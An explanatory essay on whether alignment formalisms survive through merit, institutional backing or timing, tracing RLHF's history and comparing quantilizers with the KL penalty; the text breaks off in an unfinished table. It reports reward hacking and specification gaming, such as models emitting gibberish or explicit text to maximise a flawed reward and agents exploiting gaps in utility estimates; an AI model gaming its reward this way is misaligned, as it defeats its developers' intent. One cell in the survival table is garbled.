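# Why some alignment formalisms survived: merit, institutional backing and timing

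## Merit, backing and timing as explanations of why a formalism survives

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Since about 2011, some of its researchers have proposed formalisms, which are mathematical definitions, models or theorems meant to state or solve part of the problem. A formalism can be as large as a theory of how an ideal agent should reason, or as small as one extra term in the quantity that a training run maximizes. Of the many formalisms proposed, only a few still matter to anyone who builds or studies AI systems.

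The few surviving formalisms may have been better than the rest, or large laboratories, leading conferences and funders may have happened to support them, or they may have arrived when the technology was ready. The explanation matters in practice. If the field keeps its best tools, a newcomer can ignore what it has dropped, but if it keeps whatever its richest institutions took up, some good tools are probably going unused.

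"Survive" is too coarse a word for this, since a formalism can flourish in journals and have no effect on any product. Three grades of survival are enough:

- **In use:** developers train or evaluate AI systems with the formalism. Example: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward to people's judgements of a model's outputs and then train the model against that reward.
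- **Under study:** researchers still publish new results with the formalism, but practice does not depend on it. Example: infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses all fall short of the real world, on which a small group goes on proving theorems.
- **Dormant:** authors cite the formalism but no longer develop or apply it. Example, with some room for argument: safe interruptibility, a 2016 definition of when a learning agent does not learn to avoid an operator's interruptions.

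The grades describe what people do with a formalism, not how good it is. If they also measured quality, the claim that good formalisms survived would be true by definition.

Merit, the first candidate explanation, covers the traits of the formalism itself: whether its theorems are correct, how general it is, how little computation it takes to apply, and whether it relates to measurable quantities. If merit explains survival, the same formalisms would have survived with different sponsors. A strong formalism that went dormant because it lacked a sponsor would count against this explanation, and so would a weak one that survived because it had a sponsor.

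Backing is the money, staff, computing power, prestige and publicity that an institution lends to a formalism. According to this explanation, a rival would have survived instead if the same institutions had put the same effort behind it. The explanation fails if formalisms without backing last for decades, or if well-backed ones fade. In the top grade, a company that trains its models with a formalism is also backing it, so backing can explain that use only if it came first.

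Timing is whether the models, data and hardware a formalism needs existed when its inventors proposed it. The timing explanation holds that moving the proposal ten years in either direction would have changed whether the formalism survived. A formalism that stayed neglected long after everything it needed was available would be evidence against this explanation.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) makes the best argument for treating timing as a separate cause rather than a detail of merit or backing. Its title refers to cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available software and hardware, not because it is better than the alternatives.

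Hooker's main case is the neural network. The central algorithm for training one is backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection in the network contributed to an error. By her dates, researchers invented it in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which later transformed image recognition, appeared in 1982, and researchers paired them with backpropagation in 1989. Yet the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Hooker attributes most of the delay to hardware. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, and the general-purpose processors of the time had to pass the data through one narrow channel to memory. Graphics processors, designed for video games and animation, could do many such multiplications in parallel. In 2012 a Google team needed 16,000 processor cores to train a network that classified cats,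 and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

Merit cannot explain that delay, since most of the mathematics was in place before it began. Lack of backing does not explain it well either, because institutions in the 1980s were paying for expensive special-purpose computers. They funded Japan's fifth-generation computer project and the Connection Machine, whose maker went bankrupt after its initial funding from the American defence research agency DARPA ran out. According to Hooker, most of these machines favoured logic programming, then the mainstream of AI, and were poorly suited to neural networks.

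Timing is harder to separate from merit. Computational efficiency is part of a formalism's merit, but it depends on the hardware. Hooker discusses capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition that runs tolerably on general-purpose processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. One could call that a defect of the networks or of the chips. A workable rule is to treat the number and kind of operations a formalism requires as a matter of merit, and the existence of machines that perform them well as a matter of timing.

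Hooker's evidence is biased toward ideas that eventually succeeded. Neural networks lost out at first, and their later success is the proof that they deserved to win. There is no such proof for ideas that lost and never got a second chance. Hooker partly concedes this problem, writing that it is "hard to model the counterfactual" of an idea's fate on different hardware. The history shows that bad timing can hold back a good idea for decades, but not how often this happens.

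Hooker also borrows from the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* the principle that success needs several things to go right together, so the lack of any one of them is enough for failure. If that holds for formalisms, one missing factor may fully explain why a formalism went dormant, but explaining why one came into use will always require several factors.

### Whether success and failure need the same kind of explanation

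Philosophers and sociologists of science have argued over a general version of this problem since the 1970s. David Bloor, a founder of the "strong programme" in the sociology of knowledge, held that the same types of cause should explain beliefs whether they are true or false, rational or irrational, successful or unsuccessful. Shahryari (2021), in *A Tension in the Strong Program*, points out that this does not require identical causes, and a passage of Bloor's quoted in Iseda's *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* allows that causes other than social ones "will cooperate in bringing about belief". According to Feher (1996), the philosopher Larry Laudan replied that if a person reached a belief by deliberating, the reasons explain it, and that only a belief without such a history needs to be explained by sociological or other causes. Laudan accepted that rational beliefs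 have causes but denied that the causes had to be social.

Feher objects that hardly anyone holds a belief for no reason at all. A person who infers that there are seven planets because there are seven virtues has also deliberated, so Laudan's test either counts almost every belief as rational or quietly relies on present-day opinion about which reasons are good. *Truth, rationality and the sociology of science* (1984) goes further and rejects the assumption that sociology may deal only with claims that are not rational. Iseda recounts a dispute in physics that illustrates the problem. In 1969 Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravity waves, but other physicists could not replicate the result, and by 1975 they had agreed that his experiment was at fault. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the participants and found that they had weighed one another's reputation, laboratory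 size and even nationality. Allan Franklin answered that there were technical grounds for rejecting the result. Weber had blamed his critics' different algorithm, but attempts with his own kind of algorithm also failed, and he admitted an error in his data analysis. Collins then conceded that such reasons had mattered but maintained that they had not been enough to settle the dispute. Bloor's rule is the safer one for studying formalisms, because nearly every survivor has some merit, and an inquiry that stopped at the first good reason would never ask who funded it. Franklin's reply is a reminder to examine merit as well, since a formalism without a sponsor may also have been wrong.

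### Why merit and backing are hard to separate

Asking about both causes does not yet tell them apart. When two possible causes occur together, so that nobody can assign the effect to either one, statisticians speak of confounding. Merit and backing tend to occur together for ordinary reasons. Funders read proposals and choose the work that looks promising; if they have any judgement at all, the formalisms they pick are better than average before a cent arrives. Researchers also take their ideas with them when they change employer. A formalism that shows up at a second laboratory can look as though a new set of experts had examined and endorsed it, when all that happened is that its inventor got a new job. (The second laboratory may of course have hired the inventor because the idea was good, which brings merit back in.)

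Backing can also raise merit, at least as people measure it. Once a class of machine learning models wins recognition, more researchers adapt it to new settings and tune it, which improves its results. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) calls this a valid way to make progress, but asks how much the same time, talent and computing power would have achieved with a different class of models. The paper also recomputed the rankings of about 55 language models on subsets of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a standard test suite. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models ranked first. If rankings vary that much even with numerical scores, judgments about the merit of a theorem about idealized agents deserve at least as much caution. Prestige may also sway human judges, an effect that experiments on peer review have tried to measure.

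An invented example shows how badly confounding can mislead. Of 20 formalisms, 10 are strong and 10 are weak. Sponsors back 8 of the strong ones and 2 of the weak ones, which leaves 2 strong and 8 weak formalisms without a backer.

Suppose first that merit alone decides, so that every strong formalism survives and every weak one goes dormant. Of the 10 backed formalisms, 8 are strong and survive, compared with 2 of the 10 unbacked ones. Anyone who recorded backing but not merit would see that backed formalisms survive four times as often, and would wrongly credit the backing.

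If backing alone decides survival, every backed formalism survives and no other does. Again, 8 of the 10 strong formalisms survive (80%) and 2 of the 10 weak ones do (20%). A mathematician who graded only the theorems would find the same fourfold advantage for strong formalisms and wrongly attribute it to merit.

A formalism might also need both merit and backing to survive, as the *Anna Karenina* principle would suggest, or either might be enough.

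| Group | Number | Merit alone decides | Backing alone decides | Both are necessary | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, backed | 8 | survive | survive | survive | survive |
| Strong, unbacked | 2 | dormant never, survive | dormant | dormant | survive |
| Weak, backed | 2 | dormant | survive | dormant | survive |
| Weak, unbacked | 8 | dormant | dormant | dormant | dormant |

Sixteen of the 20 formalisms have the same outcome in every column, so studying them cannot distinguish between the worlds. All the information comes from the 2 strong formalisms without a backer and the 2 weak ones with one. The most famous successes tend to be both good and well funded, so they provide almost no evidence on this question. An obscure theory with solid mathematics and no large laboratory behind it provides much more.

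Four formalisms are a small sample, and luck also affects which ones survive. Suppose merit is the only one of the three explanations that matters, and a strong formalism has an 80% chance of surviving. The chance that both of the strong unbacked formalisms survive is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. That leaves a 36% chance that at least one goes dormant, and an observer could easily attribute this to its lack of backing. A handful of cases can therefore make one explanation more likely relative to the others, but they are too few to support a percentage for each.

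Judging merit by present reputation can distort the comparison even more. If backing alone decides survival and observers judge merit this way, they will rate the 2 strong formalisms that went dormant as weak and the 2 weak ones in wide use as strong. The record will then show 10 formalisms rated strong, all backed and in use, and 10 rated weak, all unbacked and dormant. Merit and backing will both fit this record perfectly, because the four cases that could distinguish them have been misclassified. Judging each formalism by what its mathematics could do when it appeared, before it was tuned or became well known, avoids this problem.

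### Comparisons that can tell them apart

Nobody can rerun the history of alignment research with different sponsors behind each formalism, so researchers can only look for cases where one cause stayed nearly fixed while another varied.

Comparing one formalism before and after it gained backing keeps the mathematical idea the same while the support changes. Learning a reward from human comparisons is one example, since academic researchers worked on it before the large laboratories took it up. If progress jumped when the sponsor arrived, that is evidence that backing mattered. But models and hardware improved in the same years, so the jump could be due to timing. It helps to check whether groups without a rich sponsor began to succeed at about the same time.

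A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the best few percent of the actions that a trusted starting policy would propose. The KL penalty, a term in the training objective of many language models, discourages a model from moving away from its starting policy. Both keep an agent near behaviour that people already trust, and their mathematics is similar, but they had very different sponsors and unequal backing. When two formalisms this similar fare differently, merit in the broad sense is unlikely to be the reason. A small practical difference could still be the reason if one is much easier to compute during training.

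DeepMind researchers worked on both safe interruptibility and causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show what an agent has an incentive to do. If two formalisms backed by the same laboratory receive different grades, the laboratory's reputation cannot explain the difference. The amount of support might explain it, because a laboratory can give one project years of staff time and another only enough for a single paper.

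When researchers independently arrive at the same mathematics, a single sponsor can't explain the coincidence. The cause is more likely the problem itself or the tools of the day. Rediscoveries that cluster soon after a new tool appears suggest timing, while rediscoveries scattered over decades suggest that the idea is a good answer. This reasoning requires ruling out hidden contact, since an idea can spread through a talk or a shared colleague without leaving a citation. Even then, merit may be only part of the explanation. By Hooker's count, researchers independently discovered backpropagation three times, which is good evidence of merit, but its success still depended on the arrival of graphics processors.

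## Learning rewards from human comparisons, before and after the large laboratories

RLHF is the alignment formalism most widely used in practice. Small public grants funded work on its central idea for years before OpenAI and DeepMind backed it.

### The comparison model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. The designer writes the reward as a formula, but for many tasks nobody can write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula can lead to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Yet a person who can neither write the formula nor demonstrate the task can often tell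 which of two attempts went better.

The comparison model turns such judgements into a reward. A person watches two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. Let R1 be the sum of the rewards over the first segment and R2 the sum over the second. The model assumes that

probability of preferring the first = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)),

where exp(x) is the number 2.718 raised to the power x. With sums of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Equal sums give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters: sums of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so comparisons cannot settle how high the rewards are overall.

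Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952, long before AI alignment research began, as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Chess Elo ratings use the same principle, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

In practice the designer knows people's choices but not the rewards behind them, so the designer builds a neural network that assigns a reward to each moment of behaviour and adjusts it until its predictions fit the choices. The penalty for a bad fit is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual choice. If the rewards in two segments sum to 2 and 1, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, when the person picks the first segment and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, when the person picks the second. In the second case, the next adjustment raises the rewards in the second segment and lowers those in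 the first. Christiano and colleagues also allow for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71.

Once the network predicts people's choices reasonably well, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize the predicted reward. Meanwhile, people keep comparing clips of the policy's current behaviour, and the network keeps learning from their answers. This continued feedback matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, using a program in place of the human judge, the agent that played the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and its rallies never ended. The network had never seen such behaviour, so it had not learned to give it a low reward.

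For a language model, the two segments are two answers to the same prompt, and the reward network gives each whole answer a single score. Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting behaviour. Some now use direct preference optimization, which fits the model to the comparisons without a separate reward network.

### Before the large laboratories

The earliest direct precursor was TAMER, a framework that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented in 2009. A person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, rather than comparing behaviors. The program learns a reward function from these signals, and the agent acts on it. TAMER therefore already learned a model of the judge from raw feedback, although in settings simple enough for an agent to learn the task quickly.

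Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, at a public research group near Paris, began studying how robots could learn from human comparisons through work on swarm robotics. A swarm's goal describes the group's behavior, so nobody knows what reward a single robot should get, and an expert cannot easily demonstrate its part. In 2011 they proposed a loop in which the robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and tries a new policy.

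A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) aimed to learn more from each ranking. Its program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, describes a demonstration by the share of time it spends in each cluster, and scores it with a weighted sum of those shares. To choose the next demonstration, the program estimates the weights twice for each candidate, once as if the expert liked it and once as if the expert did not, and picks the candidate with the best expected result across both cases. The program uses clusters because earlier experiments suggested that it could not learn the score directly from the weights of the neural network that controls the robot, where a tiny change can alter the behaviour completely.

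They tested the method on two small problems. In one, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the other, the program sets the drug dose of a simulated cancer patient over twelve months and has to trade tumour size against toxicity. The policies were neural networks with 37 and 397 adjustable parameters. A program took the place of the human expert and ranked the results, for instance by placing the patient with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end higher. After about 15 rankings, the method matched inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning reached that level sooner (in its second round on the cancer problem, and after seven rounds on average with the car), but it had a good demonstration to start from. A European robotics project and a French-Japanese one paid for the work.

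Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, dropped the requirement that the expert judge whole performances. Working at Oregon State University on a US Office of Naval Research grant, they asked the expert to compare short clips, most of them ten time steps long. They assumed the expert has an ideal policy in mind, tends to prefer the clip closer to what that policy would have done, and errs more often when the two clips are about equally close. The learner keeps a range of guesses about the ideal policy and narrows it with each answer.

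Their four tasks were standard exercises: swinging a two-link robot up into a handstand, driving the same underpowered car, balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a bicycle upright. The largest policy had 100 parameters. A program again served as the expert. The method learned the target behaviour on all four tasks. On the car, the learner needed more than 500 randomly chosen questions about clips to match the result of 50 well-chosen ones. Choosing carefully helped little on the handstand and the bicycle.

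By 2012, researchers had published ways to learn a model of the judge, use judgements of short clips and choose what to ask. Both 2012 papers report success on the problems they set, so the approach had merit by the standards of its day. But neither showed that it worked with real people or on anything harder than a textbook exercise, and both relied on descriptions of behaviour that would not have carried over to raw video, so it was reasonable at the time to doubt that the approach would scale.

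### What was new in 2017

Christiano and colleagues, a team of six drawn mainly from OpenAI and DeepMind, claim to have scaled up an existing idea. They write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as the later work of Akrour's group, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's.

| | Akrour and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
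|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hill-climbing car, simulated cancer treatment | Handstand, hill-climbing car, pole on a cart, bicycle | 8 simulated robotics tasks, 7 Atari games |
| Judge | A program | A program | People, mostly hired contractors |
| What the judge compares | Whole demonstrations | Short clips | Clips of 1 to 2 seconds |
| What the program learns | Weighted sum over clusters of readings | A target policy | A reward, as a deep neural network |
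| Support | European and French public funds | US Office of Naval Research | OpenAI and DeepMind |

The deep network removed the need for hand-made descriptions of behaviour. In the Atari games it worked from the screen image, with the score blacked out so that the agent could not see its reward. Deep networks brought their own difficulties, and part of the method's novelty is how it handles them. It averages several reward networks and trains them at the same time as the policy.

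Judges spent only 30 minutes to five hours on each task, answering 700 questions for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game at three to five seconds per question. They saw less than 1% of the agent's experience. In the Atari games, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million time steps in a training run, or 0.55%. The team gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as in Akrour's experiments, for less than ten times the human time, because judges can compare short clips much faster than whole performances.

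With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all the robotics tasks. They also learned a lot on most of the games, but with human judges the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro it beat the standard algorithm, because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking a car. The team also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula. The results with human judges come from single runs, and a member of the team judged two of the robotics tasks, so small differences between tasks mean little. The main finding, that a few hours of judgements by untrained people can guide a deep network through millions of steps, does not depend on such differences.

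A university department could have paid for an Atari run, which the team put at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the American minimum wage. Those figures leave out salaries and failed attempts, which must have cost far more. The tools were new, however. The reinforcement learning algorithm for the robotics tasks dated from 2015 and the one for the games from 2016. In 2016 other researchers also used deep networks to scale up two neighbouring methods, inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning. These parallel advances suggest that better tools, rather than one sponsor's generosity, made the work possible. But the 2017 paper followed the new tools so quickly that the timing is weak evidence about whether a university group would have done the same by 2018 or 2019.

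In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of the early work on AI safety, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. The grant clearly supported the laboratory, but it is a poor explanation of the 2017 paper's result. The paper acknowledges support from OpenAI and DeepMind and does not mention the foundation, and the experiments were cheap. If the money mattered to RLHF, it was by helping to sustain a laboratory where people could work on the idea for the next several years.

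### From video games to chatbots

Those years were necessary because the idea did not transfer to language at once. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) that he and his colleague Alec Radford built a language-model prototype in mid-2017. It used LSTMs, an older design than the transformers behind today's systems, and did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, a schedule he now calls about two and a half times too optimistic.

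Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and started a larger team in 2018. That team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. The sponsor, the formula and several of the people were the same as in 2017, but the language models had changed, as had the staff and infrastructure OpenAI devoted to them. Irving later told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that the team had struggled for a while to get language models to follow instructions and had then decided to make the models stronger. His account supports timing as an explanation, although OpenAI influenced that timing by building the stronger models itself.

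After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and a group that Ryan Lowe came to lead took the method into production as InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in January 2022. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Few results in the history of alignment formalisms show practical merit so plainly. However, the researcher Beth Barnes thinks the small model probably overfitted to its judges, since it was trained to please that group of raters.

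ChatGPT followed in November 2022. According to *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), it grew directly out of WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model look things up online, and it reused much of that project's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, as "WebGPT minus the Web". It kept the question-and-answer format and RLHF training but dropped the unreliable browsing.

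In 2026 developers still use learned preference rewards, alongside other signals. Where a program can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or code that has to pass tests, they can reward a correct result directly and need no model of anyone's preferences. They use learned rewards for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal reasonable. Under Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, an AI model makes some of the comparisons, and Ngo describes the company as moving steadily in this direction. He expects grading work that nobody can easily verify to become the next bottleneck in making models more capable. If he is right, the problem that the comparison model addresses will become more important, whether or not humans still make the comparisons.

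### Whether others would have built it

The argument over what would have happened without the OpenAI group began as an argument about harm. Some people in AI safety hold that RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually, that this became more certain as models became more valuable, and that his group did it before it mattered commercially. He also doubts that ChatGPT owed its success to RLHF. He thinks supervised training, in which a model imitates good example dialogues, would have had nearly the same effect. In his view, ChatGPT caught the public's attention because it offered a free chat window when few people had noticed how good language models had become.

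Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered in the comments that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between the two and that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF, not counting Anthropic because it consisted largely of the same people.

GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, so the interval was nearly two and a half years. A year and a half is about the time from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. The correction helps Habryka's argument, because it gives the rest of the field longer to act, but two other facts weaken his argument. The underlying model had improved between GPT-3 and the GPT-3.5 series behind ChatGPT, as Christiano pointed out, so RLHF was not the only difference. DeepMind also presented Sparrow, a dialogue model trained with RLHF, in September 2022, two months before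 ChatGPT. However, Geoffrey Irving, who led the Sparrow project, had started the language-model team at OpenAI. Habryka's claim is wrong for laboratories in general but holds up for laboratories without a link to Christiano's circle, and he later said that a counterexample from such a laboratory would change his mind.

The absence of an independent group is limited evidence, because only a laboratory with a strong language model could have tried, as the failed prototype of 2017 shows, and few had one for most of the period. But Google had both a capable model and ample money, and it built its dialogue model LaMDA, from early 2022, without RLHF. That makes it hard to believe that RLHF was about to appear everywhere. It also supports Christiano's suspicion that the likeliest world without RLHF is one where cruder methods worked well enough.

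There is little evidence on whether alternatives to RLHF worked as well. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3.5 series, by supervised training on outputs that people had rated highly. It trained the next version, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano judged the difference between them real but modest. One commenter found ChatGPT, which was also trained with RLHF, clearly better at dialogue than text-davinci-002. Another, who worked with the models most days, noticed a much larger improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 than from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. OpenAI may have changed other things between the versions, so RLHF may not account for all of the differences.

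Habryka's other example was the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, which called itself Sydney and behaved erratically in early 2023. He took it to represent the best alternative to RLHF and concluded that the alternative was not commercially viable. But the claim that Sydney had no RLHF was another commentator's guess, and a further participant in the discussion answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, though neither of those had RLHF. One commenter proposed that RLHF helped most by preventing bad answers, which matters a great deal to a company with a reputation to protect. This is probably right, since it fits both the modest differences in ordinary use and the scandal over Sydney.

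Ngo takes Habryka's side on this point and cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano. The citation is weaker than it looks, because Christiano's claim is about how much RLHF adds to supervised training. Ngo adds in brackets that the 175-billion-parameter model had received supervised training, but the sentence he quotes from OpenAI names only GPT-3. A win over plain GPT-3 shows the effect of the whole InstructGPT procedure, including its supervised stage, so it does not isolate what RLHF added.

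Ngo argues more broadly that researchers who justified their work as AI safety drove the development of RLHF at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. In his account, each group told itself that someone else would do it anyway, although the likely someone else was another group of safety researchers. The names and dates fit his account. Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper, and Amodei went on to lead Anthropic. Jan Leike and Miljan Martic, who also co-wrote it, worked with Ngo at DeepMind in 2019 on training virtual characters to follow instructions, when DeepMind was using the same methods for little else involving language. Irving then brought his experience from OpenAI to DeepMind. Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021 and took over Christiano's team. Because the three laboratories' early work on RLHF involved overlapping groups of people, their adoption of it does not amount to three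 independent judgements of its merit.

Documents from the time also show the safety motive. They matter because Ngo writes partly from memory and aims to hold colleagues to account, and he has withdrawn one of the post's criticisms of Amodei after seeing new evidence. The introduction to the 2017 paper already links the method to worries about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said he had not expected Sparrow to work, because just using reinforcement learning "seemed too easy". If the people with the most money doubted the method, a group that believed in it for other reasons could speed up its development by years.

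Ngo's own description of the work limits his thesis, though. He writes that these projects differ very little from what a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have done. If so, such a person would have had reason enough to build RLHF without any concern for safety, which makes Christiano's prediction that somebody would do so more plausible. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how to supervise AI work that people find hard to judge, made the related point in reply to Ngo that many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, so progress on alignment was bound to have commercial value. The reply does not settle who would have noticed that value first.

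Much of the disagreement is about how history works in general. Christiano told Habryka that he tends to think "fundamentals matter more" and that Habryka sees things as more contingent. The earlier literature supports Christiano on the idea itself. The 2017 paper cites ten studies of reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, published between 2011 and 2016, and one of them, by Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues in 2012, already applied the approach to dialogue control. Since people kept returning to the idea without encouragement from a large laboratory, someone would very likely have applied it to large language models eventually.

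When RLHF would be adopted, and in what form, was less certain. Christiano now thinks that most follow-up work to RLHF performed poorly on models of GPT-3's size and began to work only later, so the field could have waited. His estimate of the model size needed for debate, another alignment proposal, was off by about a factor of 100. If the field had waited, the first widely used chatbot might well have been a system like LaMDA, tuned on good examples, with a learned reward added only after users had drawn out enough embarrassing responses. After ChatGPT's release, other developers had a working example to copy, so their adoption of RLHF does not show what they would have done on their own.

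## Quantilizers and the KL penalty: related mathematics with unequal backing

OpenAI used the KL penalty when it first trained transformer language models on learned rewards, and the penalty is still a standard part of RLHF. About four years earlier, a researcher at a much smaller organisation had proposed the quantilizer, which is closely related mathematically but never became a standard training method.

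### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of idealized agents. She worried about agents that always take the action with the highest estimated utility, a measure of how good the result would be. If the estimate leaves something out, the highest-scoring action may exploit the omission. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash.

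A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution over possible actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and keeps the best ones until their reference probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to the reference probabilities. With q = 1, it copies the reference distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an agent that takes the action with the highest estimated utility among those with nonzero reference probability.

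The safety guarantee follows from this construction. The kept actions had a total probability of q and now have a total of 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before. (An action that straddles the cutoff gains less.) All other actions drop to zero. If D(a) is the reference probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability and h(a) the harm the action does, then Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q, and

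expected harm of the quantilizer = sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ sum of D(a) × h(a) / q = (1/q) × expected harm of the reference.

With q = 0.1 and an expected harm of 0.01 under the reference, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. Relying on this bound requires trusting that the reference rarely does harm, but not knowing which actions are harmful or writing down h. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. Taylor also showed that, among all strategies that keep the same tenfold limit, the 0.1-quantilizer has the highest expected utility by the agent's own estimate.

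The derivation assumes that harm is never negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee fails if an action's omitted effects can be bad or good, with no limit on the good. A reference can then look harmless on average because large harms and large benefits cancel out, while the top 10% may contain only the harms. In that case, simply imitating the reference has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

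Repeated choices are another weakness. An agent that quantilizes afresh at each of ten steps, with q = 0.1, can make a harmful ten-step sequence up to 10 billion times as likely as under the reference. MIRI's announcement listed repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly. A later forum post, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, extends quantilization to whole sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

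Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. A car that had to reach a finish line was rewarded for moving right, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and a pinball program could score by trapping the ball, which the designer did not want. He built each quantilizer by training a network to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilizers beat the reward maximizers on all three tasks. They also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theory predicted an advantage. The experiments were small, with five training runs per quantilizer and a network of two 20-unit layers for the car, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform at scale.

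### The KL penalty and its solution

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and a reference ρ, it is the average of log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over answers y drawn from π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The KL penalty enters the training objective as

expected reward − β × KL(π, ρ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

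π*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which turns into β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. The solution therefore keeps the reference's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. With β = 1, an extra point of reward makes an answer 2.72 times as likely relative to its rivals.

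*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes RLHF with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. It calls the motivation for the penalty "not widely understood", despite the popularity of RLHF.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) uses the penalty to keep the model's answers varied, to keep them in the range where the learned reward is reliable, and, in its writing tasks, to keep the text coherent. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings of half-words and exclamation marks. A coding mistake showed that the penalty could keep text coherent without keeping its content acceptable. The mistake flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model went on writing fluent text while seeking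 the lowest ratings. Because the judges had been told to mark down explicit sexual content, the model learned to produce nothing else.

### Equal distance, different guarantees

The two formalisms are connected because a quantilizer's KL divergence from its reference distribution is log(1/q). Every action the quantilizer can take is 1/q times as likely as under the reference, so the log ratio, which the KL divergence averages, is log(1/q) for each one. For q = 0.1, the divergence is 2.3 nats.

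The quantilizer limits the ratio for every action, whereas the KL divergence limits only an average. Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer: ordinary ones with reward 1, good ones with reward 2, and a very rare kind that the reward network badly overrates. Each overrated answer does 10,000 units of harm, and the others do none. The KL penalty uses β = 1.

| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Overrated | Expected harm |
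|---|---|---|---|---|
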